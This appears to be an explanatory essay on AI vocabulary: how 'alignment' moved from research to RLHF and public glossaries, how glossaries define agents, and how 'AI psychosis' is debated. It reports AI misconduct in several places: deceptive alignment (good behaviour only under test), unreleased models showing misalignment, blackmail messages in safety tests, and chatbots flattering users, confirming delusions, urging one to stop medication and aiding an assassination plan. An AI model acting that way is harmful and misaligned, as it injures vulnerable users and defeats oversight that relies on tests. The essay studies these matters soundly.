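The second part is a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned to imitate the contractors. $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the imitating model gave it. If training raises an answer's probability from 10% to 40%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.14 points. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a rough guide. Without it, the LLM could drift towards strange answers that happen to get high scores. (A larger $\beta$ here means less change. In the formula from Shapira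 and colleagues earlier, a larger $\beta$ meant more.)

The last part rewards the model for still predicting text from its pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets how much this counts. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF alone made the model worse at some standard language tests, a drop they call an "alignment tax".

Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the RLHF stage took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. From then on, a company could describe "aligning" a model as a project with a budget and an end date.

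The formula doesn't refer to the user's intentions, truth or harm. These can enter only through the examples that contractors wrote and the score $r_\theta$. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Usually only one person judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the models align with this group's preferences, not with "human values" in any broader sense.

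Some of InstructGPT's faults illustrate the older definitions. It gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, which would make it a small outer alignment failure. InstructGPT also did what users asked even when that could cause harm. When told to write something toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3. This was an improvement by the standard of following the user's instructions but a decline by the standard of harmlessness.

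### Company documents of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's more recent documents use "alignment" in at least three senses. In the broadest, the word is simply paired with "safety". *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes safety as enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones. *Hello World*, the first post on the company's blog for alignment researchers, describes research on safety and alignment as work shared by many teams.

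OpenAI used "alignment" more narrowly in a livestream on 28 October 2025, which *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety* summarises. It divided safety into five layers: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. Value alignment concerns what the AI fundamentally cares about, and OpenAI called it the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence. Because reliability is a separate layer, a chatbot that couldn't do arithmetic would be unreliable but not misaligned. This usage is much closer to Christiano's definition than to "helpful, honest and harmless".

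By 2026 "misalignment" also referred to incidents that could be counted. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, with six initial reports. Such a framework has to start from behaviour, because investigators can observe what an agent did but not what it cares about. Companies then try to establish the reasons when they assess particular incidents. Starting from behaviour is probably right for a reporting rule, but a report of misalignment doesn't by itself show that a system has the wrong values.

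OpenAI still appears to consider alignment an unsolved problem. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it commits $7.5 million to outside research on risks from misaligned AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in 2026 that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, OpenAI had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it installed new safeguards.

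### What the public definitions leave out

The CNET glossary's definition of alignment, "tweaking an AI to better produce the desired outcome", doesn't explain why Altman would talk of stopping a training run instead of tweaking the model. Khan and Skillings add that the word can refer to anything from moderating content to maintaining positive interactions with humans. They mention hostile superintelligence under "AI safety" instead.

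Three other public entries come closer to research usage. A 2023 glossary in The Conversation, where academics write for general readers, describes the alignment problem as a discrepancy between the objectives we intend for a system and its output. The University of Michigan's *AI Literacy Glossary* defines alignment as how far a model's behaviour matches intended goals, values or policies. TechTarget's *Artificial intelligence glossary* defines it as trying to get an AI system to function as intended, in anything from writing a sentence to conforming to moral standards, and adds that this gets harder as systems become more complex.

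All four definitions rely on "desired" or "intended", and none allows for the possibility that people may intend different things. The Conversation's "our" comes closest to naming someone, but a chatbot's developer, its users and everyone else may want different things from it. For example, the shopping agent that earns commissions for its developer produces the outcome its developer wants rather than the one its users want.

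The Conversation and Michigan also judge a system by what it produces, not by what it is trying to do. The Conversation's example is a 2015 incident in which Google Photos labelled pictures of black people as "gorillas". This was a serious harm, and by Michigan's definition it is clearly misalignment. But Google hadn't rewarded such labels, and Hubinger and colleagues include image-classifying networks among the systems they compare to bottle caps. A more accurate classifier would not have made the mistake, so a reader who takes this as the standard case will expect misalignment to fade as AI improves. The best correction to this impression is in The Conversation's own entry, which says that a misaligned system can be advanced in performance.

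The most important omission from the four entries is that a system might behave well only while someone is testing it. If alignment is how well behaviour matches a policy, developers can measure it by watching the system behave, and such a system would get a perfect score. MIRI's agenda, which helped to establish the word, had already warned that good test results aren't enough. Michigan's definition would need only a few more words to cover this, such as "including when nobody is checking".

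These gaps do little harm in everyday use. A student who learns from Michigan's glossary that a rude chatbot is badly aligned has learned something true. The CNET definition is more likely to mislead people about risk, because it makes alignment sound like routine maintenance. Someone who thinks of it that way has no reason to worry when a company releases a powerful model before finishing the alignment work.

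### Is the wider meaning a mistake?

One complaint about the wider meaning is that it confuses an unsolved problem with a routine one. Companies make chatbots more polite and obedient every few months. If people call that "alignment", "we aligned the model" sounds like a solution to the problem Wiener raised, when it may mean only that contractors liked the replies. Christiano had no strong view about which problem should get the name, but he thought researchers needed some term for getting an AI to try to do the right thing, to distinguish that problem from others, such as working out what people want.

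The word "alignment" is now vague even within the field. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Alignment* (2025), reproduces a major AI conference's call for papers on alignment, whose topics include security against deliberate misuse, government regulation, and public participation in choosing values. A newcomer couldn't tell from this list what alignment excludes. Outside the field the word is vaguer still. One of Liberman's readers, who works in tech, recalls raising a concern with a manager, who replied, "I am totally aligned with you".

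Askell and colleagues defend the broad definition by arguing that present-day failures are a good place to start on the larger problem. They share the concern that aligning extremely capable AI may be a different kind of problem, but they think the best way to find out is to try to align current systems first. If those attempts kept failing, they argue, that would be a strong reason for caution in building more powerful systems. Ouyang and colleagues add that working on real products quickly shows which methods work, though they admit that it doesn't address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

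The bakery chatbot supports this defence, because it has the same fault as Wiener's bottle factory and anyone can study it today. Deceptive alignment supports it less well. A system can't behave well only in tests unless it can tell a test from real use, so years of success with systems that lack this ability reveal little about later ones that have it. How much the early work helps therefore depends partly on how gradually AI develops. OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI and now sees the first such system as one point in a longer progression. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praises the clarity of the company's position but strongly disagrees with several of its key assumptions.

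Altman's remark about unreleased models suggests that misalignment is already a practical problem, since a developer has stopped training because of it. It also suggests that the methods that made InstructGPT agreeable have not solved the problem.

Other critics think that both sides neglect the question of whom an AI is aligned with. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single operator. It argues that alignment has an unavoidable political side, because people need to agree on the principles to prevent some from imposing their views on the rest. Another of Liberman's readers says more bluntly that the people who deploy these systems are the ones who need aligning.

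They have a point. A chatbot that tries its hardest to help a fraudster write convincing letters fully meets Christiano's definition, and people told only that it is "aligned" would not suspect this. But deciding whom an AI should serve doesn't ensure that it will. The company in the bakery example chose the right people and sincerely wanted to help them, and its chatbot still cost them £1.4 million.

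## Public glossaries since ChatGPT

Someone who looks up "alignment" is more likely to find it in a list of AI terms on a news site or a university help page than in a research paper. Newspapers published such lists before ChatGPT. *「AI (人工知能)用語集」ニューヨーク・タイムズ(英字新聞)で英語を勉強する* (2018), an English lesson on a Japanese blog, goes through one from the New York Times. Many more appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times published a new one by Adam Pasick in March 2023, and TIME, The Conversation, CNET and Axios published theirs by the end of that year.

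### Who writes them, and for whom

Journalists write most of the best-known glossaries, usually for readers who feel left behind. Khan and Skillings tell CNET's readers that they will struggle in a job interview, or even at a happy hour, without words like "hallucination" and "claw". TIME's *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence* is more political. It is meant to help the public take part in arguments about AI, so it also has entries on lobbying, regulation and competitive pressure.

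TechCrunch's staff wrote their glossary to define the researchers' jargon they often have to use in their articles, according to the early version reproduced in OODA Loop's *From LLMs to hallucinations, here’s a simple guide to common AI terms*. By July 2026, the version that Сизов posted in Ukrainian also addressed people who build AI products or invest in them.

At least five new guides appeared in English between August and October 2026. *Etzioni on AI* (2026), by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, gives a blunt verdict on each of about 30 terms, including "agent". In September VandeHei wrote his questions and answers for Axios, and Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026) offered nine terms for understanding the "AI apocalypse". On 19 October CBS News published a list by Lauren Fichten, who covers online extremism as well as AI. The radio programme Here & Now released its guide the same day.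 Iowa Public Radio's *A plain-English guide to AI jargon* (2026) introduces that guide and compares the growth of the jargon to the growth of "the armies of rogue bots".

Universities write glossaries for their staff and students. MIT Sloan, a business school, has one on generative AI. Bowdoin College's *AI Glossary* separates basic terms from technical ones. The University of Idaho's help desk warns that the definitions in its *AI Glossary* may change. Other glossaries are compilations, such as *Key Terms*, an unsigned list that credits the New York Times, CNET and three other publications.

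The table shows which of the four words each list defines. CNET has three rows because its glossary kept changing. The *ChatGPT Glossary* had 50 terms in Khan's April 2025 version and 61 in January 2026, and Khan and Skillings had cut it to 54 by June.

| Glossary | Date | Agent | Alignment | Anthropomorphism | AI psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
| The Conversation's *AI to Z* | 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
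| *Key Terms* | Undated | No | No | Yes | No |
| MIT Sloan | Undated | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| University of Idaho | Undated | Yes | No | No | No |
| CNET (Khan) | April 2025 | Yes, as "agentive" and "autonomous agents" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bowdoin College | September 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| CNET (*ChatGPT Glossary*) | January 2026 | Yes, as "agentive" and "autonomous agents" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
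| CNET (Khan and Skillings) | June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TechCrunch (Сизов) | July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |

Both lists from 2023 define "alignment" but not "agent". Every list dated 2025 or 2026 defines "agent", but only CNET's also defines "alignment". The sample is small, and Axios' *All the AI terms you need to know* (2023) already included the idea of an agent under the term "autonomy", which it defines as the capacity to pursue a goal without human direction at every step.

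Still, the change makes sense, because companies began selling agents to the public in 2025 and readers needed the word, whereas nobody sells alignment to consumers. By January 2026, Il Post's *Vocabolario minimo dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) had "agente" in its subtitle. In July 2026, TechCrunch's list explained that an agent books tickets and maintains code, but it had no entry for alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what people intend.

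### How CNET's glossary changed

CNET's list had 41 terms in September 2023. Between April 2025 and January 2026 it gained 11 entries and lost none. Four of the new entries concern problems: "AI psychosis", "prompt injection", "slop" and "sycophancy". By June 2026 Khan and Skillings had removed 10 entries, including six product names, such as ChatGPT and Sora, and added "agent, agentic", "claw" and "vibe coding". A claw is an agent that users allow to work through the files and programs on their computers.

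Removing the product entries was sensible because they went out of date fastest. In April 2025, Khan's entry for Google Gemini still described ChatGPT as having no information from after 2021 and no internet connection, although OpenAI had added web search the year before.

The entry for "agentive" was odder. In both April 2025 and January 2026, it described systems that can pursue a goal without constant supervision, then distinguished them from "agentic" ones. An agentic framework is "in the background", while agentive frameworks are "out front, focusing on the user experience". By this definition, a program that pays your bills overnight is agentic, but it becomes agentive if it does the same thing in a chat window while you watch. None of the research definitions of an agent depends on what the user sees. A reader looking up "agentic" after seeing it in the news would have found it only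 as a contrast to "agentive", a much rarer word.

Khan and Skillings replaced this with a single entry. It defines an agent as AI that executes a task, "often autonomously", and "agentic" as the umbrella term for such software. This is a clear improvement, though the definition alone is so broad that a spam filter would satisfy it. Their example explains more than the definition does, because it shows that an agent can spend money: the agent reads your grocery list in one app, then places the order and pays for it using others.

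The two versions of "AI psychosis" differ less. In January the entry opened with "a non-clinical term describing a phenomenon" in which people become overly fixated on chatbots, and ended by repeating that it was not a clinical diagnosis. The June version dropped the opening phrase but kept the disclaimer at the end. The edit removes a repetition, but the entry now reads less like a definition of a label and more like a description of an established event, in which fixation on a chatbot leads to a break from reality. Whether the fixation comes first is a medical question. Neither version covers the slang sense that spread among software developers in early 2026.

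Khan and Skillings made little or no change to some entries that needed more work. The entries for "AI safety" and "weak AI" are identical in all three versions, and the entry for "alignment" differs by one preposition.

TechCrunch has revised its glossary too, and its titles show roughly how much it expects of its readers. The early title promised a simple guide to common terms. By May 2026 the title was *So you’ve heard these AI terms and nodded along; let’s fix that* (2026), with an introduction that called the list "a living document". By September it was *Opaque recurrence, and other AI terms that you should probably know*. (Opaque recurrence is, roughly, reasoning that a model carries forward in its internal numbers instead of in text that people can read.)

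### How definitions travel

Glossary writers borrow from one another, often openly. MIT Sloan credits the New York Times as its inspiration, and the borrowing shows in its wording. *Key Terms*, which also draws on the Times, mentions models "composing poetry, music and fictional stories", and MIT Sloan has "musical composition, poetry crafting, and even the creation of fictional narratives".

Bowdoin College in turn lists MIT Sloan as one of four sources it adapted. MIT Sloan defines agents as "autonomous or semi-autonomous AI entities" that can perform tasks, make decisions and use tools in pursuit of goals. Bowdoin kept the quoted phrase but replaced most of the rest with the ability to make decisions "with some amount of independence". The new wording repeats the meaning of "autonomous" and omits tools, which largely determine what an agent can change. Bowdoin's example of an assistant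 that books appointments partly makes up for this. Bowdoin also kept "embeddings" but left out "anthropomorphism", which a student who uses a chatbot every day probably needs just as much.

Definitions can include claims about the world. The anthropomorphism entry in *Key Terms* almost certainly came from the Times, because it spells "A.I." with full stops, as the Times does, while much of the list doesn't. According to this entry, a chatbot "is not capable of having emotions". MIT Sloan similarly states that AI systems have no feelings or consciousness. That may well be true, but researchers at Anthropic who studied emotion-like patterns inside a model treated it as an open question. Anthropomorphism can be defined as attributing human traits to machines without settling that question.

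VOA Learning English's *Important Terms and Ideas for Describing Artificial Intelligence* adapts a glossary by the news agency AFP for English learners. Its definition of artificial intelligence comes from ChatGPT, which described machines "programmed to think, learn and make decisions". No author can be asked what "think" means here. ChatGPT was trained on text that very likely included glossaries, so the definition may have come from one. Another website reposted the lesson under the same title in 2025.

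Translation can distort a definition more than paraphrase does. The Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's list renders the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence as "ШІ", the Ukrainian abbreviation for "AI", so it applies OpenAI's strict definition of AGI to all AI. By that definition, a spam filter isn't AI, and a reader who considers ChatGPT to be AI would conclude that it already outperforms most workers.

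Old versions also stay in circulation, uncorrected, after their publisher revises them. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT Glossary 41 AI Terms that Everyone Should Know* reprints CNET's list from 2023, including the promise that it "will continuously be updated". GIANT Health, a conference in London, linked to a 46-term version of CNET's *ChatGPT Glossary*, and the blog beSpacific quoted one with 53.

### Where glossaries put the danger

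Khan and Skillings describe "alignment" as a matter of tweaking and put catastrophe under three other entries. They define "AI safety" as a field concerned with AI's long-term impacts and with how it might suddenly become a superintelligence hostile to humans. "Foom" is the idea that once someone builds artificial general intelligence, it may already be too late to save humanity. "Paperclips" refers to the thought experiment about a machine that destroys humanity to make more paperclips.

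Someone who read these entries together would reasonably conclude that AI is dangerous only if it becomes superintelligent, and that today's systems just need adjusting. The entry for "weak AI", which is supposed to cover most current systems, supports that conclusion.

The present dangers that the glossary mentions come from criminals or from chatbots that are too agreeable. Khan and Skillings warn that criminals may hijack agents to get confidential data, and their entries on sycophancy and AI psychosis describe harms to people who use chatbots now. No entry describes an agent that exceeds its instructions when nobody has tampered with it, the kind of incident OpenAI's reporting framework is for.

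"Hostile" is also misleading, because the paperclip machine acts without malice. Khan and Skillings themselves call the destruction of humanity an "unintended consequence" of its goal. Someone who expects hostility would look for malice and might ignore a system that is pursuing the wrong target very effectively.

CNET's definition of "AI safety" is too narrow, even as a report of how people use the phrase, because safety researchers today also work on cyberattacks, fraud and faulty agents. Its separate entry for "AI ethics", which covers bias and data, does reflect a real division between two groups of researchers, though that division was sharper in 2023 than it is now.

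TIME's glossary has nearly the opposite problem. It describes alignment as one of the most profound long-term safety challenges in AI, unsolved and not fully understood. This is much closer to what the researchers who popularised the word meant, but a reader who knew only this definition would be puzzled to hear that a company had finished aligning a chatbot. Cross-references partly fill this gap. The entry on RLHF leads to one on the "shoggoth", an internet joke that depicts an LLM as a monster in a smiley-face mask to suggest that training may change a model only on the surface.

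Some entries cover both uses of "alignment". IBM's *What is AI alignment?* explains that alignment is often a phase of fine-tuning, and that the "alignment problem" is the growing difficulty of anticipating and controlling models as they become more advanced. TechTarget's *AI alignment* distinguishes the operator's goals, the goals developers specify in the system, and the goals the system actually pursues. This is close to the distinction between outer and inner alignment, without the mathematics. Axios' 2023 definition, the ways in which developers' goals "do, or don't, match" those of their systems, at least allows for misalignment.

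VandeHei describes the danger as a current one more directly than any of these. He writes that people who run the leading companies worry that AI will increasingly act on its own, and that they have seen "rising examples" of this in private tests. He also explains that nobody can fully describe what happens inside a model when it produces a particular answer. Readers need to know this to understand why developers can't simply find and fix the fault.

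Lack of space excuses only some of these gaps. CNET's entry for alignment has 23 words, compared with about 120 in TIME's, so it had to leave things out. But Khan and Skillings gave paperclips 60 words, and alignment can be defined in 19: "Getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, including when nobody is checking. No known method guarantees it." This definition doesn't say whose intentions count, which would take another sentence.

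A short glossary entry can say what kind of thing a word refers to, give an example, and warn that people disagree about its meaning. TechCrunch does all three for "AI agent", which it says can mean different things to different people. A short entry can't settle borderline cases, which takes thresholds and worked examples like Bent's, and it has no room to explain evidence. TIME's entry on existential risk reports that researchers in a 2022 survey gave, on average, a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and go extinct. It doesn't mention that the 10% was the median answer, or that the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive.

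### Expert and official glossaries

Specialists tend to be less confident about definitions than journalists. The *Glossary* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines only four terms, none of them among the four in this report, and notes that AI has "no single authoritative definition". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, tells students in *What is AI alignment?* that there is no strict consensus about which name belongs to which idea, and that it is only explaining its own usage. The Belfer Center's *Glossary of AI Terms* likewise presents its definitions as the ones the centre uses in its work.

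These definitions are explicitly stipulative. Most public glossaries read like reports of common usage, even where no common usage exists. Quanta Magazine is an exception among news outlets because it tells readers that "hallucinations" and "reasoning" are contested. Specialist glossaries can be narrow. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* opens with "AI timeline" (an expectation about when human-level AI or a similar milestone will arrive), a poor starting point for someone who only wants to know what a chatbot is.

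Official glossaries handle disagreement over definitions in different ways. NIST's *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023) collects definitions from existing documents and often gives several for the same term, leaving the reader to choose. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) gives one definition per term, because companies and auditors need to agree on what they are checking. It defines an AI agent as something that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. The University of Idaho's help desk gives its users nearly the same definition.

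The standard defines autonomy much more strictly. It calls a system autonomous only if the system can change its own goals or its intended range of uses without outside intervention or oversight. CNET's grocery-buying agent would not meet this definition, though Khan and Skillings describe agents as often autonomous. So a company could truthfully tell an auditor that its shopping agent isn't autonomous and tell its customers that it is. A customer who heard only what the auditor was told might wrongly assume that a person approves each purchase.

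The best short definition of alignment is probably in the glossary of the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025. It defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values, and adds that these may be those of developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The word "propensity" separates what a system tends to do from what it can do, and the list raises the question of whose intentions are meant. The definition is only two sentences long, so a news glossary could easily include it.

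### Newsroom style rules

A newsroom's style rules affect every story it publishes, so they reach readers who never open a glossary. The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American news organisations follow, added guidance on AI in August 2023. It tells journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, because the systems have no thoughts or feelings even if their replies give that impression, and not to use "he" or "she" for an AI tool.

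Campaigners think headlines still break this principle all the time. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by the Washington privacy organisation EPIC, gives examples such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself". Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* puts more of the blame on companies, which describe their products as communicators and have them write "I" and "me". It concedes that anyone who tries to rephrase such language is working against common usage.

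EPIC's rule is too broad, though, because it counts language as anthropomorphic for treating a system as autonomous, as well as for implying consciousness or intent. An agent that orders groceries while its owner is asleep does act without step-by-step direction, and a reporter who avoided saying so would leave out the most important fact about it.

The rule is also hard to follow, even for people who agree with it, partly because the field's own vocabulary makes some anthropomorphic wording unavoidable. MIT Sloan warns against treating AI as a colleague, then defines reasoning models as ones that "think through complex problems step by step". VandeHei describes an LLM as a machine that learns to reason, and a few lines later answers "NO" when his imaginary reader asks whether LLMs think like humans.

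Motives are easier to remove. EPIC objects, for example, to the headline "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail". An editor could have written "Anthropic's New AI Model Wrote Blackmail Messages in Safety Tests", which is the same length. This version keeps the alarming part and adds that it happened in a test, without making any claim about what the model was thinking.

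## AI psychosis, from a 2023 editorial to two meanings in 2026

Researchers had used "agent" and "alignment" for years before either word became common in the news, but journalists and internet users spread the phrase "AI psychosis" in the summer of 2025, before psychiatrists had agreed on what it covered. Many psychiatrists still dislike it. By early 2026, software developers were also using it as slang for their own obsessive excitement about AI agents.

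### A prediction about delusions

In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published the editorial "Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?" He had tried ChatGPT and, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions.

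*ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises Østergaard's argument. A chatbot seems alive although its user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought this conflict might set off psychosis in someone predisposed to it, especially if the chatbot confirmed the person's far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, so he made up examples. In one, a user believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. In another, someone stays up all night with the chatbot, works out a plan to save the planet by cutting carbon emissions, and emails it to Al Gore.

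Østergaard asked about delusions, one symptom of psychosis, and only in people already prone to psychosis. His editorial doesn't use the phrase "AI psychosis", although people sometimes credit him with coining it. *Chatbots and delusions*, a later editorial, describes the 2023 concern as "merely based on speculation".

The medical label came with the news stories. Rolling Stone wrote in May 2025 about people losing relatives to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies", and the New York Times wrote in June that a chatbot's answers had sent people "spiraling". On 28 June the website Futurism reported that people were ending up in jail or psychiatric hospitals after "ChatGPT psychosis". Psychology Today published an article on "AI psychosis" in July, and by 20 August the phrase was in a BBC headline. Dolan's headline from the same month uses "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI-induced delusions" as if they meant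 the same thing.

Østergaard's editorial had been getting about 100 views a month. Between May and June 2025 that rose to more than 1,300, and users, relatives and journalists wrote to him about episodes much like the ones he had imagined. The rise came after OpenAI released, and soon withdrew, an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic.

One of the best-known stories concerned a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. As Dolan retells it, the chatbot told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. It encouraged him to stop taking his medication and promised that he could fly if he believed it completely. He spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it before he realised that something was wrong. This account alone doesn't establish a diagnosis of psychosis.

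### What counts as psychosis

Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* uses "psychosis" for a group of serious symptoms in which a person largely loses touch with reality, mainly delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. People can have these symptoms in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression, or after taking certain drugs.

DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*). Suppose a chatbot praises a man's new mathematical formula, he believes the praise, and a mathematician then shows him the error. He was mistaken but not deluded if he gives up the formula, but he may well be deluded if he decides that the mathematician belongs to a conspiracy to suppress it.

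The most common objection to "AI psychosis" is that the term implies more symptoms than the cases show. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 media reports with colleagues. He told Scientific American that the cases his team analysed showed clear signs of delusional beliefs but no hallucinations or disordered thought of the kind found in a chronic disorder such as schizophrenia. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) find that the available accounts mention hallucinations and disordered thought far less often than delusions.

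The label can still be accurate. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, point out that the current DSM defines psychosis by "one or more" core symptoms, so delusions alone can be enough. The objection is stronger when applied to how the public understands the word. Many people associate psychosis with hearing voices and lifelong illness, and someone who had delusions during two weeks of chatbot use may have had neither.

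News reports are also weak evidence that hallucinations are absent, because a journalist who reads a chat log can see what the user believed but not whether the user was hearing voices at the time. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, reported in 2025 that he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use, and that the symptoms included hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

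*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians and believed that others could hear her thoughts. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. A headline about the chatbot could leave out that she also had a fever, a racing heart, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia. These can all point to a physical illness, and her doctors investigated that possibility extensively.

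### Competing names

The proposed alternative names differ in which symptoms they cover and how far they imply that the chatbot is to blame. James MacCabe, a colleague of Morrin's at King's, has suggested "AI delusional disorder". This describes the main symptom more accurately, but it sounds like a diagnosis. The existing diagnosis of delusional disorder requires delusions that last at least a month, and some of the chatbot cases ended sooner.

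Tong and colleagues also think the cases don't fit delusional disorder well. People with that condition usually function fairly well outside the subject of their delusion. The chatbot users in the reports often had bizarre beliefs and changed their whole way of life, which Tong and colleagues consider closer to schizophrenia, except that sensory hallucinations are uncommon in these cases. But they rely heavily on media accounts, and reporters are unlikely to write about people who hold a strange belief but otherwise function normally.

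They prefer "AI-induced psychosis" for its "greater etiological precision", meaning precision about causes. In the next paragraph, they explain that they don't mean "induced" causally, and that nobody yet knows whether chatbots cause these episodes, worsen them or just supply their subject matter. That fairly describes the evidence, but it removes the reason for choosing the word. The American Psychiatric Association's podcast *Psych News Special Report AI Induced Psychosis* goes further, discussing a preliminary proposal to treat "AI-induced psychosis" as a possible new syndrome.

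"Associated" is safer than "induced" because it implies only that the AI use and the symptoms occurred together. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions". This is the most cautious of the names, and it fits most of the published cases. It could be too narrow for someone whose main problem is mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy that can come with delusions.

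People who keep the term "AI psychosis" mostly defend it as shorthand. Hudon and Stip use it "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label" and say they aren't proposing a new illness. Olisaeloka and colleagues keep it because clinicians, researchers and the public already use it. Keeping it is also practical because a worried family will search for the phrase they saw in the news. In *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) prefer the variant in their title, which at least specifies the kind of AI involved.

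"AI psychosis" seems acceptable as shorthand in headlines and searches, as long as the article says "delusions" soon afterwards. It is harder to justify in research, where people need to agree on which patients to count. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, complains in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* that people now apply the label to any case in which AI plays any part. He thinks this makes it harder to hear about people whose psychosis a chatbot may really have caused.

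### Four roles for a chatbot

Torous proposes asking what the AI did instead of whether something is AI psychosis. In 2026, he published a typology with four roles in a Lancet journal, together with Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and Spencer Roux, who advises on the patient's perspective.

- **Catalyst.** The chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. In Denmark, a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT kept confirming this and urged him to hide it from people who wouldn't understand. Doctors treated him in hospital for mania with delusions.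 Seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.
- **Amplifier.** The chatbot worsens symptoms that a person already has. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who thought that online media contained coded messages for him, and who avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. Six weeks of medication helped only a little. He grew more secretive and began to spend most evenings alone with an AI system.
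- **Co-author.** The chatbot and the user develop a story together, and the story leads to risky action. In 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill the Queen. Torous cites court records showing that a chatbot had encouraged him when he said he was an assassin, and had helped turn the idea into a plan.
- **Object.** The delusion is about the chatbot. Rolling Stone interviewed people whose husbands or wives believed that ChatGPT was alive, or that they had brought it to life themselves as its "spark bearer".

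The object role shows why the distinction matters for treatment. Torous imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking away the chatbot probably won't stop the schizophrenia, and the next delusion may be about something else. But if a patient has been managing an illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot starts keeping her awake every night, taking away the chatbot might help a lot.

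One chatbot can play several of these roles for the same person, because the roles describe different things. Catalyst and amplifier describe how the chatbot affected the course of the illness, co-author describes how the conversation went, and object describes what the delusion is about. The Danish student's chatbot, for example, could also count as a co-author, since it supplied connections between his ideas and world events. The typology is more useful as a set of questions for a doctor to ask than for sorting patients into categories.

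The catalyst is also hard to establish in any single case. The student was finishing a thesis while close relatives were seriously ill, and some people his age have first manic episodes without using a chatbot. He is sure the episode wouldn't have happened without ChatGPT. His psychiatrists agree, but point out that nobody can observe what would have happened if he had never used it.

### The proposed feedback loop

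Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a loop that starts with ordinary use, such as help with an essay. The chatbot is useful, so the user comes to trust it and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects. Loneliness or stress makes longer sessions more likely, and because nobody seems to be judging, the user shares ideas that friends might laugh at. The user may also begin to treat the chatbot as sentient.

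The chatbot tends to agree with the user, and it can invent plausible details that support whatever they are discussing. The user becomes more certain and says so, and the chatbot agrees with the stronger version of the belief. Neutral events begin to seem full of personal meaning, which psychiatrists call aberrant salience. The user sleeps less and sees fewer people, so others have fewer chances to object, and the chatbot becomes the user's main source of advice.

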